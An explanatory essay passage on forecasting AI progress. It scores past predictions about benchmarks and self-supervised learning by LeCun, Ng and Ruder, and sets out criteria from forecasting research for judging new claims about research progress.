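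The title of the December 2024 question doesn't mention extra data, but the result of 86.1 makes sense only if Metaculus applied the same rule. Some forecasters may not have realised this. They gave a 10 per cent chance to a score above 92, which models had already reached if extra data counted and were very unlikely to reach if it didn't.

The rule can't be the whole explanation for February 2023, because anyone who read the title knew about it. Forecasters seem to have missed how it would affect researchers' choices. Once a pretrained network could score 95 per cent, researchers had less reason to spend months raising the record without pretraining from 86 to 87. The record's history suggests that people had left the benchmark. It rose by 1.3 points between January 2022 and February 2023, then didn't rise at all in the next 22 months. When many teams are still competing, someone usually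 gains at least a few tenths of a point in that time.

This evidence is circumstantial. The record would also be unchanged if many teams had tried and failed to beat it, or if better results existed and whoever resolved the question missed them. Counting the new one-shot results published each year would distinguish between these possibilities. A sharp fall after 2022 would mean that researchers had moved on, while a number that stayed high would mean that the problem had become harder. The dates fit abandonment better than a sudden increase in difficulty.

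Forecasters need to estimate the probability that researchers will abandon a benchmark separately from the risk of slow progress. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that researchers keep working on a benchmark and the record should then reach 89, and a 40 per cent chance that they leave it at 86. The average is 87.8, but the record is unlikely to end up there. A good forecast would have one peak near 86 and another near 89, while extending the trend gives only the higher one.

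### When the leaderboard closes

Abandoned benchmarks also become harder to check. Papers with Code, a website where volunteers recorded the best published scores on thousands of benchmarks, was for years the easiest place to look up the state of the art. Meta, which ran the site, closed it in July 2025.

The website's closure can't explain the misses on miniImageNet, because all four dates had passed by then. It could affect one remaining question in the series, which asks for the best score without extra data on 14 December 2026. The forecasters' last estimate was 90.5 per cent. Forecasting closed in April 2025, three months before the website did, so they could not account for the closure.

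Whoever resolves the question can still search the research papers, but this takes more work and makes it easier to miss a result. If they missed the record, the question would resolve too low and the forecast would look more over-optimistic than it was. Using the last saved copy of the leaderboard would be worse, because it would treat a score from mid-2025 as the record for December 2026 and miss any progress in between.

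Metaculus could instead resolve the question as ambiguous. That would be fair to the forecasters but would slightly distort the overall record. The questions most likely to lose their source are about benchmarks that researchers have stopped using, and forecasts on those benchmarks tend to be too high. Excluding these questions would make forecasters look less overoptimistic than they are.

If Metaculus finds a reliable figure and applies the rule strictly, 90.5 per cent will probably be too high. To reach 90.5, the record would have to rise by 4.4 points in two years, after rising by 1.3 in the previous three and a half.

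## Forecasts that label-free learning would become the main method

In the best-known forecasts about learning without labels, leading researchers said that it would become far more important, or that it made up most of intelligence. They did not say what would count as success or by when, whereas Efros and Malik's gelato bet specified a program to beat, a benchmark and a deadline.

A judge can still check separately whether such a forecast was right about which methods would gain ground, when this would happen, and what kind of data and training would bring it about. Most of these forecasters were right about the methods, but few gave a date, and several favoured the wrong kind of data and training.

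### The 2015 review

In a May 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that unsupervised learning had helped revive the field but that supervised learning had since overshadowed it. They expected unsupervised learning "to become far more important in the longer term", because people and animals learn mostly by observing the world.

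Strictly speaking, the forecast could not have been proved false, because it gave no deadline for "the longer term" and no way to measure "far more important." It was still a substantive forecast, because purely supervised systems were having most of the success in 2015 and the three were predicting a reversal.

They expected much of the progress in vision to come from networks that use reinforcement learning to decide where in a picture to look. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards based on the results. Later label-free image systems, such as MoCo and DINOv3, don't use reinforcement learning.

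In language, they expected recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to have a large impact "over the next few years" once they learned to attend to one part of the text at a time. Attention did turn out to be crucial, but it succeeded in the transformer, a 2017 design that drops the recurrent part and compares all the words with one another directly.

A figure caption in the review also mentions next-word prediction, the training method that later succeeded. The eight works the review cites on unsupervised learning include a 2008 paper by Pascal Vincent and colleagues on restoring damaged inputs, the general technique behind masked-word prediction. So LeCun and his colleagues knew both methods, but their passage on the future of unsupervised learning doesn't single out either one.

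### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the most famous version of the forecast in a keynote at the NIPS conference in December 2016. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him as saying, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". He called supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. A longer version from a 2019 lecture, recorded in tgll's *PAISS19 AI Summer School*, adds that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake.

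The NIPS keynote *Predictive Learning* mainly makes a claim about what intelligence consists of. Its abstract comes closest to giving a date when it describes learning from unlabelled images, videos and text as the challenge "of the next several years". This does not predict that the challenge will be met in that time, so failure to meet it would not make the abstract wrong.

In slides from January 2017, LeCun (2017) attached numbers to the layers of the cake. He estimated how many bits of information each kind of training gives the machine, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A reward gives a few bits for some samples, and a label gives 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. The lower figure is about right for ImageNet, since picking one of 1,000 categories conveys at most log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. Predicting video gives millions of bits, though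 LeCun warns that "these are unreliable bits!"

By 2019 LeCun had replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", but this doesn't seem to have been an attempt to rescue the forecast by rewording it. The 2017 slides define unsupervised learning as a machine predicting any part of its input from any observed part, with future video frames as the example. The slides in LeCun (2019) give the same definition and example for self-supervised learning.

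LeCun said he adopted the name "self-supervised" because "unsupervised" is "a loaded and confusing term". Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra, explains that the old word suggests training with no feedback, whereas self-supervised training uses far more feedback than training on labels. The new name excludes some methods that the *Nature* forecast covered, such as grouping similar items, which have been far less successful.

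### Ng's ranking

At the same conference, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, ranked types of machine learning by how much he expected them to drive the field's commercial success. According to *Highlights of NIPS 2016* (Ruder, 2016), Ng thought supervised learning would remain the main driver for the foreseeable future. Transfer learning, which uses what a program learned in one setting to help it in another, came second, ahead of unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

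Ng drew the ranking as a chart on a whiteboard. Ruder reproduced it in *Transfer Learning* and apologised for the unlabelled axes. Because neither axis has a scale, the chart doesn't show when transfer learning was supposed to take off or how large it should have become.

The method that became dominant fits both Ng's ranking and LeCun's cake analogy, although the two seem to conflict because, as Ruder noted, the cake leaves out transfer learning. Developers pretrain a model on unlabelled text, as LeCun hoped, and then adapt it to other tasks, which is transfer learning.

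Whether Ng was right about transfer learning depends on how the term is defined. Ruder's post described it as reusing labelled data from a related task, which pretraining on raw text doesn't do. Two years later, Ruder's *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* used a broader definition that covers knowledge from any source. By that definition Ng was right, although he ranked unsupervised learning too low.

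In the 2017 post, Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with language), also made his own forecast that unsupervised and reinforcement learning would have only "a comparatively small commercial impact in the foreseeable future" and would mostly stay in research papers. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that industry was routinely using transformers, all of them pretrained without labels. Ruder gave no deadline, but his forecast failed within about four years, a period that is hard to exclude from "the foreseeable future".

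### How a program learns by predicting words

Success came first in language, through a training task that needs nothing except text. In next-word prediction, a neural network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a score, z, to every entry in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 words and word fragments. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(word) = e^(z for that word) / (sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary)

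In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder used the example sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". If the vocabulary had only three words, and the network scored "delicious" at 2, "cold" at 1 and "the" at 0, the formula would give them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

If the next word in the original text is "delicious", the penalty is −ln(0.67) ≈ 0.41, and if it is "cold", the penalty is 1.41. This penalty is the log score with the sign flipped, so the network, like a human forecaster, does best on average by giving true probabilities. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this for billions of words.

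Ruder argued that a network can't predict words well without learning a lot about language. To predict "delicious" after "The service was poor, but the food was", it has to learn that an adjective can come next, which adjectives describe food, and that "but" signals a contrast with the poor service.

Masked-word prediction works almost the same way, except that the program hides words throughout a passage. Google's BERT, which made the method popular in 2018, was trained with 15 per cent of the words hidden. The network uses the text on both sides of each gap to assign probabilities to possible missing words. In an example from Meta AI, one unknown animal chases another "in the savanna", so the network should give lions and antelopes higher probabilities than cats and mice.

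A network trained to fill in hidden words sees the text on both sides of each one, which helps it represent the meaning of a passage. But it is penalized only for errors on the hidden words, so it learns less from each text, and Ruder reports that training is typically two to four times slower than with next-word prediction. Next-word prediction also makes it simple to generate text. The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again, which is how chatbots produce their answers.

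#### Why it worked for text before video

The size of the vocabulary explains much of the difference between text and images. When either "lion" or "cheetah" could be the missing word, a network can give each a probability because it has a complete list of possible words. No such list is practical for images. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

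A network that must predict a single picture may do even worse. If a ball could roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blend with a faint ball on each side, which never happens.

Text was also researchers' best source of training data. In his 2018 post, Ruder compared tasks that might serve as a general first round of training for language. The most popular question-answering dataset had just over 100,000 examples, one of sentence pairs had 570,000, and one for English–French translation had 40 million, while next-word prediction could use any text.

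The labelled collections had flaws too. In the sentence-pair task, a program labels whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the pairs had left such regular clues that a program could label about 67 per cent of them correctly from the second sentence alone, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

### A forecast with a one-year deadline

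Ruder's 2018 post contains the most precise forecast of the group. He thought it "very likely that in a year's time" people working on natural language processing would download pretrained language models instead of pretrained word embeddings.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. In the older systems, each word had the same list in every sentence, so "bank" had one list whether it meant a riverbank or a place to keep money. Embeddings supplied only the first layer of a network, and the rest was trained from scratch. In three new systems, including OpenAI's first GPT model, the whole network was pretrained. Embeddings had typically added two or three percentage points on tasks with little data, whereas the new systems often beat the previous best results by 10 to 20 per cent.

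This forecast has a direction, a date and a route, so a count of what practitioners were using in July 2019 could have shown it false. Ruder didn't specify such a count, but in 2019 he wrote that pretrained language models had become "ubiquitous" in "little more than a year". He was judging his own forecast, and he had helped to develop one of the three systems. There is also support from LeCun, who wrote in *Learning From Observation* around the end of 2019 that models of this kind held the records on all the major language benchmarks. If "very likely" meant 90 per cent, the forecast's Brier score is 0.01.

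Researchers had adopted earlier breakthroughs just as quickly. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement, and that image recognition changed over within months. Anyone who assumed that practitioners soon switch to whatever wins by a wide margin would have made much the same forecast as Ruder. He still had to recognise that the margin was real, and a year earlier he had expected unsupervised learning to stay mostly in research papers.

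### Video and generated images

LeCun correctly forecast the rise of self-supervised learning, but he says in the 2026 interview that he "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP" (natural language processing). He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years. To predict what happens next in a video, a machine would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently, so he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He now says that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text.

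KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016) quotes LeCun calling generative adversarial networks (GANs) and their variations "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years" in machine learning. In a GAN, one network produces pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. LeCun expected the second network to learn so much about pictures that researchers could reuse it to classify them.

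Piekniewski (2016), in *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, agreed with LeCun about which problems mattered but strongly doubted that adversarial training would get him very far. That forecast was right about the route to general label-free learning. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) later produced impressive images but suited language badly, because a GAN improves through many tiny changes to its output, which are possible with pixels but not with words. In 2021 LeCun and Misra described methods of this family as "very inefficient to train" for images.

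LeCun's forecast for 2020 is easier to judge because it has a date: "In 2020, I expect self-supervised methods to learn features of video and images." The forecast was safe for images because MoCo had already outperformed labelled pretraining in some tests. LeCun also wrote that researchers lacked a good way to represent probabilities over pictures and video frames but were "likely to find it soon". He expected this to "suddenly" allow machines to predict actions in videos from very few examples.

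About fifteen months later, in March 2021, LeCun and Misra wrote that researchers "may never have techniques" for representing such probabilities well. In their Turing lecture that year, Bengio and colleagues described the problem as "essentially" unsolved for video, and in 2026 LeCun called it mathematically intractable. His earlier forecast is his clearest miss, but critics can identify it only because he gave a rough date, which most of the other forecasters didn't.

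The 2021 essay was more careful, acknowledging that self-supervised learning hadn't yet improved computer vision as much as language, "though this will change". Its evidence was SEER, a network that learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures and reached 84.2 per cent on ImageNet after fine-tuning with labels. DINOv3 and other systems have since moved vision in the predicted direction, but the essay gave no date or amount, so nobody can say whether they did so on schedule.

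### Predicting abstract representations

LeCun still thinks machines should learn by predicting video, but no longer pixel by pixel. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list to predict the encoder's list for the next stretch. Training measures the error between the predicted list and the encoder's list, so the encoder can leave out details that the system can't predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

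LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules. If the encoder produces the same list for every input, the system predicts perfectly but learns nothing. Preventing this "collapse" is the main difficulty in training.

Along with his proposal, LeCun forecast that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence. According to Brown University (2026), he said in a talk that the industry was counting on them to do so and called this "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, which shows that investors take his proposal seriously but isn't evidence that it works.

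The technical evidence is encouraging but limited. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to a June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a version for video. Researchers at Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of unlabelled recordings of robots. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. Doing this with so little robot data is a success for label-free video learning, but moving a few objects is far from general competence in the physical world.

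Rival companies are pursuing more detailed predictions. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble contrasts LeCun's abstract states with the "pixels and geometry" of other companies, such as World Labs, whose product turns text, images or video into 3D environments. LeCun objected in a 2026 talk that video generators hide the problem by inventing plausible details, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

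A robot deciding whether to step into a road may need only a varied sample of plausible outcomes. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture a little at a time, can produce such samples without listing every possible picture. They are at least a partial answer to the difficulty that LeCun thought might have no solution. Results with still images don't settle whether models should predict pixels, since both masked autoencoders, which fill in missing pixels, and MoCo, which compares representations, have worked well.

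For language, events have gone against him, because the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 are built on language models. The approach he calls a dead end has already led to research-level mathematics. He could reply, as he says in the interview with Manyika, that a language model combined with a search through many candidate answers is no longer a "pure" language model.

If the claim excludes every system that adds search or rewards, it is unlikely to be proved wrong but has little bearing on the systems companies build. If it includes them, it needs a test for human-level intelligence and a deadline. His narrower claim, that predicting words won't give machines a cat's understanding of the physical world, is still unresolved but would be easier to test, using robots.

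### Labels and rewards after pretraining

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, and much of that training, unlike pretraining, uses labels or rewards.

One method is ordinary supervised learning, in which experts write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces several answers, people rate them, and training makes answers like the good ones more likely. For code and mathematical proofs, a program can often do the rating instead of people, by running the code or checking the proof.

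The later stages of training used little computing at first. OpenAI reported that for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, they took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for pretraining. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning using roughly as much computing as pretraining. Two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend, but a change from 2 to 100 per cent is too large to be explained by a difference between companies.

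Image systems returned to using labels, though weaker ones. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. Facebook researchers had earlier reached a record ImageNet score, as Ruder mentions, by pretraining a network to predict the hashtags on billions of pictures.

LeCun and Misra's essay is unclear about whether captions count as labels. They write that self-supervised systems can learn from different kinds of data that occur together, such as video and sound, which would include pictures and their captions. But they also praise SEER for learning without "any metadata or annotations", which would rule captions out. The broader definition makes the forecast almost impossible to fail, because nearly everything on the web occurs next to something else. It seems more reasonable to count captions as a partial return of human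 labelling, since a person did describe the picture, though not for a machine.

#### Whether this counts against the forecasts

Of these forecasts, LeCun's cake analogy has the strongest case against it. He compared label-free learning to the cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry, but at least one developer now uses as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for label-free learning. The models that made the mathematical discoveries of 2026 also owe much of their skill at long reasoning to that training. Developers still need human labels too. LeCun himself complains that paying experts to write answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, which would not be a problem if developers no longer needed those answers.

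LeCun's defenders can reply that his cake always had three layers and that he measured them in bits. Each word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so a text of 1,000 words carries at most 15,600 bits. A reward for a right or wrong answer, the cherry in LeCun's analogy, carries at most one bit, even if the answer is 1,000 words long. Most words are partly predictable, so a realistic figure for the text might be 3,000 bits, but that is still thousands of times more than the reward carries.

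However, some bits are more useful than others. Many of those 3,000 concern which of two similar words a writer happened to choose, while the model may learn from the single bit whether a proof works. The slides' warning about unreliable bits applies here too.

In language and mathematics, learning from rewards has so far depended on pretraining, because a network must produce some good answers before it can be rewarded for them. Suppose a correct answer needs ten particular words in order. Without pretraining, a network that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a first reward to learn from. AlphaZero could learn Go without pretraining, by playing against itself, because even random play ends with a winner.

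Automatic checking also needs no human label for each answer, although people often write the problems and the tests. The growth of training based on such checks therefore hardly counts against a forecast that machines would need fewer labels. It does count against a forecast that prediction would become the main training method.

The 2015 forecast has held up, because label-free learning is far more important now than it was then, regardless of what else has grown. LeCun's cake analogy is accurate if the layers represent information, but not if they represent computing. His slides support the first interpretation, but most people who repeat the analogy leave out the numbers. Ruder's 2017 forecast was the least accurate, since both of the methods he expected to stay commercially small are now part of products that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

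### The forecasts and their verdicts

| Forecast | Terms | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 2015: unsupervised learning will matter far more | "In the longer term"; no measure | Standard first stage for language models by about 2019 | Direction right; no date to score |
| The same review: recurrent networks with attention will improve language understanding | Large impact of deep learning within "the next few years" | Attention succeeded, in transformers | Date right; route half right |
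| LeCun, 2016: unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake | No date; bits per sample in the slides | Largest share of information, but not clearly of computing | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, 2016: adversarial training is the most interesting idea in ten years | No date or stated result | Good images, but not the basis of general label-free learning | Too vague to score; wrong route |
| Ng, 2016: transfer learning will be the next commercial driver | No date; chart without units | Companies adapt pretrained models to many tasks | Right if transfer from unlabelled data counts |
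| Ruder, 2017: small commercial impact for unsupervised and reinforcement learning | "Foreseeable future" | Both became central to commercial AI | Wrong |
| Ruder, 2018: pretrained language models will replace word embeddings | One year; "very likely" | "Ubiquitous" by 2019 | Right on direction, date and route |
| LeCun, for 2020: self-supervised methods will learn features of images and video | By the end of 2020; no measure | Already working for images; video much harder | Right for images; too vague to score for video |
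| The same article: a good model of probabilities for images and video | "Soon" | Still unsolved for video in 2021, by LeCun's own account | Wrong on date |
| Meta AI, 2021: vision will catch up with language in gains from self-supervised learning | No date or amount | Large gains, with strong rivals trained on captions | Direction right; too vague to score further |
| LeCun, 2026: language models will not reach human-level intelligence | No deadline or agreed test; "pure" models only | Research-level mathematics by systems built on language models | Too vague to score |

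## How to judge a new claim about research progress

Several of the forecasts about label-free learning lacked a date or a measure, so nobody could score them properly. Readers can spot such weaknesses in a new claim long before the outcome is known. Research on forecasting gives good reasons to ask for six things: an exact target, a date with a probability, a source for judging the outcome that is likely to last, a comparison with a simple rule, a record made in advance, and a count of all the forecaster's claims.

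### Tetlock's research on expert judgement

Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions about world events from 284 experts for a book published in 2005. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that these experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. The book measured how experts typically performed when they were anonymous and had little to gain from being right, though writers often cite it as proof that experts do no better than guessing.

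A later tournament, sponsored by American intelligence from 2011, tested how accurate forecasters could become. Five research teams competed on more than 200 questions, and Tetlock's team won. The team randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy. Training and collaboration each improved it by roughly 10 per cent, and better ways of combining forecasts added about 35 per cent over a plain average. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

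The team also put the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into groups of their own. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the next year, which suggests that luck had not produced them. But most of the tournament's forecasts were about events only one to six months away, while many claims about AI are about the next five or ten years.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The paper scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

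| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did much better on nuclear weapons. Over 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both a forecast of no change and the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. Their expertise made no difference on borders. The samples were tiny (11 of the 34 forecasters in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists), so the study mainly shows that long-range skill is possible on some subjects, though you can't tell which ones from a forecaster's credentials.

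### Six things to ask for

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser describes a few existing studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, along with a new one that Open Philanthropy commissioned, and concludes that it is hard to learn much from any of them. He could not find a study that scored a large and varied set of long-range forecasts and avoided the main problems. Most of those problems were in the forecasts themselves, so readers can judge a new claim by whether it avoids them.

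#### An exact target

A 1964 forecast in the commissioned study was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it included no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000.

A claim passes Tetlock's "clairvoyance test" if someone who could see the future could judge it without asking what it means. Claims about AI often fail because they leave out how much the system may spend. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of independent attempts, a budget for ten attempts gives it a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. Ajeya Cotra acknowledges this gap in her forecasts for 2026, published on Planned Obsolescence. Where the budget matters, she allows the AI about as much money as a person would charge for the same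 task.

#### A date and a probability

Depending on the context, "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether exact numbers carry real information in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 forecasts from the intelligence tournament and rounded them to the few levels that ordinary phrases can express. Accuracy consistently fell. The Brier formula gives the size of the loss. If a well-calibrated forecaster believes 97 per cent but says only "likely", and readers take that as 75 per cent, the expected score worsens by (0.97 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.05, from about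 0.03 to about 0.08.

Asking for probabilities at two dates is a useful check. If an event has the same chance f in every year, and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 10 per cent chance of happening each year has a 41 per cent chance of happening within five years. Someone who gives 10 per cent for next year and 12 per cent for the next five years may have a reason to think the event is much less likely after the first year. More likely, they judged how plausible the event sounds and ignored the length of time.

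#### A source that will last

Muehlhauser cites a precise 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The source needed to settle an AI forecast can disappear before the forecast comes due. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey for 2025 gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI removed the category that April, so the question could not be settled. Companies' own rating systems and volunteer-run leaderboards are poor sources for a five-year question. A forecaster who has to use one can save a copy of the test and name a second source and a person to decide the result if the first source disappears.

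#### A simple rule for comparison

Anyone can build a good record by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser notes that someone who forecasts 50 per cent for every toss of a fair coin will look very well calibrated. In the long-range study, Tetlock and his colleagues therefore avoided hopelessly hard questions, such as who would be president in 25 years, and countries such as Iceland that had no prospect of building nuclear weapons.

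A claim about AI progress should come with the forecast that a mechanical rule would have made on the same day. If the rule already gives the predicted outcome a 90 per cent chance, a correct prediction is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

#### A record made in advance

When a forecast fails, its author can nearly always say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Tetlock and colleagues list these as the classic defences. They want opposing camps to agree, before the results arrive, on which outcomes should change their minds and by how much.

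The exact date a forecast was recorded matters too. Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3 and its large gain on FrontierMath. She underestimated the FrontierMath result and overestimated the results on most of the other benchmarks. A reader who didn't know the date might attribute the FrontierMath miss to particular pessimism about mathematics.

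#### A count of all the claims

Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance, has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one right. That one will look remarkable if nobody remembers the other 19. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting have this fault, with believers listing old forecasts that now look prescient and sceptics listing embarrassing ones.

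Forecasts are easier to judge when they are published together, as Cotra's were for 2026. She listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. She was about 80 per cent sure of each, so she expected to be right about four in each list. If she had published the ten forecasts separately over several months, a reader would have had to find them all before judging any.

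### Costa's audit of the evidence

A claim can meet all six demands and still rest on very little evidence. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as model releases and test results, up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose the systems for the analysis, so the percentages describe this collection and not the whole field.

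Forecasters often work out how ability rises with the computing power used in training, then estimate when developers will have enough. This requires systems whose ability and training compute are both public. Costa looked for systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon at 50 per cent success, and found seven. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

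Companies decide what to disclose, and they disclose least about their newest closed systems, so the missing figures are not random gaps. A curve fitted to the seven systems with figures may not describe the systems people most want to forecast.

Benchmarks also change. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206 (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390), so if one model's time horizon was ten times another's on the old version, it would be about sixteen times the other's on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series could mistake part of the difference between versions for faster progress.

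With so few systems, Costa could reliably detect only differences in slope of about 25 per cent or more. Detecting a 10 per cent difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Also, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from METR's programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52, however carefully METR had run each test.

A well-defined target can still be impossible to forecast. For example, the question of when an open-weight model will reach a METR horizon of 100 hours has a clear answer if METR runs the test, but the audit contains no horizon for any open-weight model, so forecasters have no trend to extend. Costa proposes that forecasters publish their evidence along with the predicted date: the exact target, the benchmark version, the model's tools and budget, the data linking predictor to outcome, how the sources depend on one another, and a plan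 for testing the method on past results.

#### The case for using imperfect measures

Forecasters have done reasonably well with measures that fail some of these tests. The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, although respondents had only short and messy series of scores. Respondents did worse on real-world effects, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. If so, even flawed scores are useful for forecasting, since having fewer of them made the forecasts worse.

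Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale of capability and checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024. The forecast would have been slightly too low, a small error for a period that included the first reasoning models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists trends in computing power and investment among the inputs with "genuine predictive signal", although it expresses doubts about forecasting methods in general.

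Costa accepts much of this, and says that a forecast based only on release dates can be useful when compute figures are missing. The disagreement is mostly about how many years the forecast covers. A benchmark usually keeps the same tasks and scoring for a year, so a one-year forecast can be made without linking versions. Over five years, scores will probably approach the maximum and the benchmark will need replacing, which makes the problems in the audit hard to avoid.

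By early 2026, METR's test was already giving imprecise results. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little under two doublings a year. Forecasters could use the result to judge roughly what the model could do, but it was far too imprecise to support a claim naming the month of the next milestone.

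### How little a few outcomes can prove

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities for four AI results were 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent. All four results happened. If they were independent, the chance of that was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or 0.003 per cent, about one in 32,000. This looks like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters.

But the calculation assumes that the four results are independent. If the other three happen whenever the least likely one does, the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one, 2.3 per cent, which is more than 700 times as high. The superforecasters never said how strongly they thought the results were connected, so their four forecasts are consistent with any chance of all four up to 2.3 per cent.

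Comparisons between groups also depend on whether the outcomes are assumed to be independent. Assuming the four outcomes are independent, the tournament's experts gave all four happening 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the ratio falls to less than four if the outcomes are fully dependent.

Even if the results were independent, multiplying the three benchmark figures together exaggerates the surprise. Each figure seems to be the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. Such figures average 50 per cent for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so the product of several is usually small. Fisher's method, a standard statistical correction for this, puts the chance of a product as low as the superforecasters' at about 0.8 per cent if the results were independent. That is still quite strong evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious, though it is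 weaker if the results were dependent.

#### Why benchmark results move together

Forecasts about different benchmarks tend to be wrong together, mainly because the same models are tested on all of them. OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores in both programming (SWE-bench Verified) and mathematics (FrontierMath), so a forecaster who hadn't expected it was wrong about both on the same day. Laboratories also copy each other's training methods, so an advance at one soon raises scores at others. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

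A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that progress turns out to be fast, in which case each of four results has a 60 per cent chance. Otherwise each has a 4 per cent chance. The overall probability of any one result is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 9.6 per cent

which is about the superforecasters' average. The chance of all four is

0.1 × 0.6⁴ + 0.9 × 0.04⁴ ≈ 1.3 per cent

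Raising 9.6 per cent to the fourth power gives 0.0085 per cent, about 150 times less. In this model, the forecaster effectively made one prediction, about whether progress would be fast, and it was wrong.

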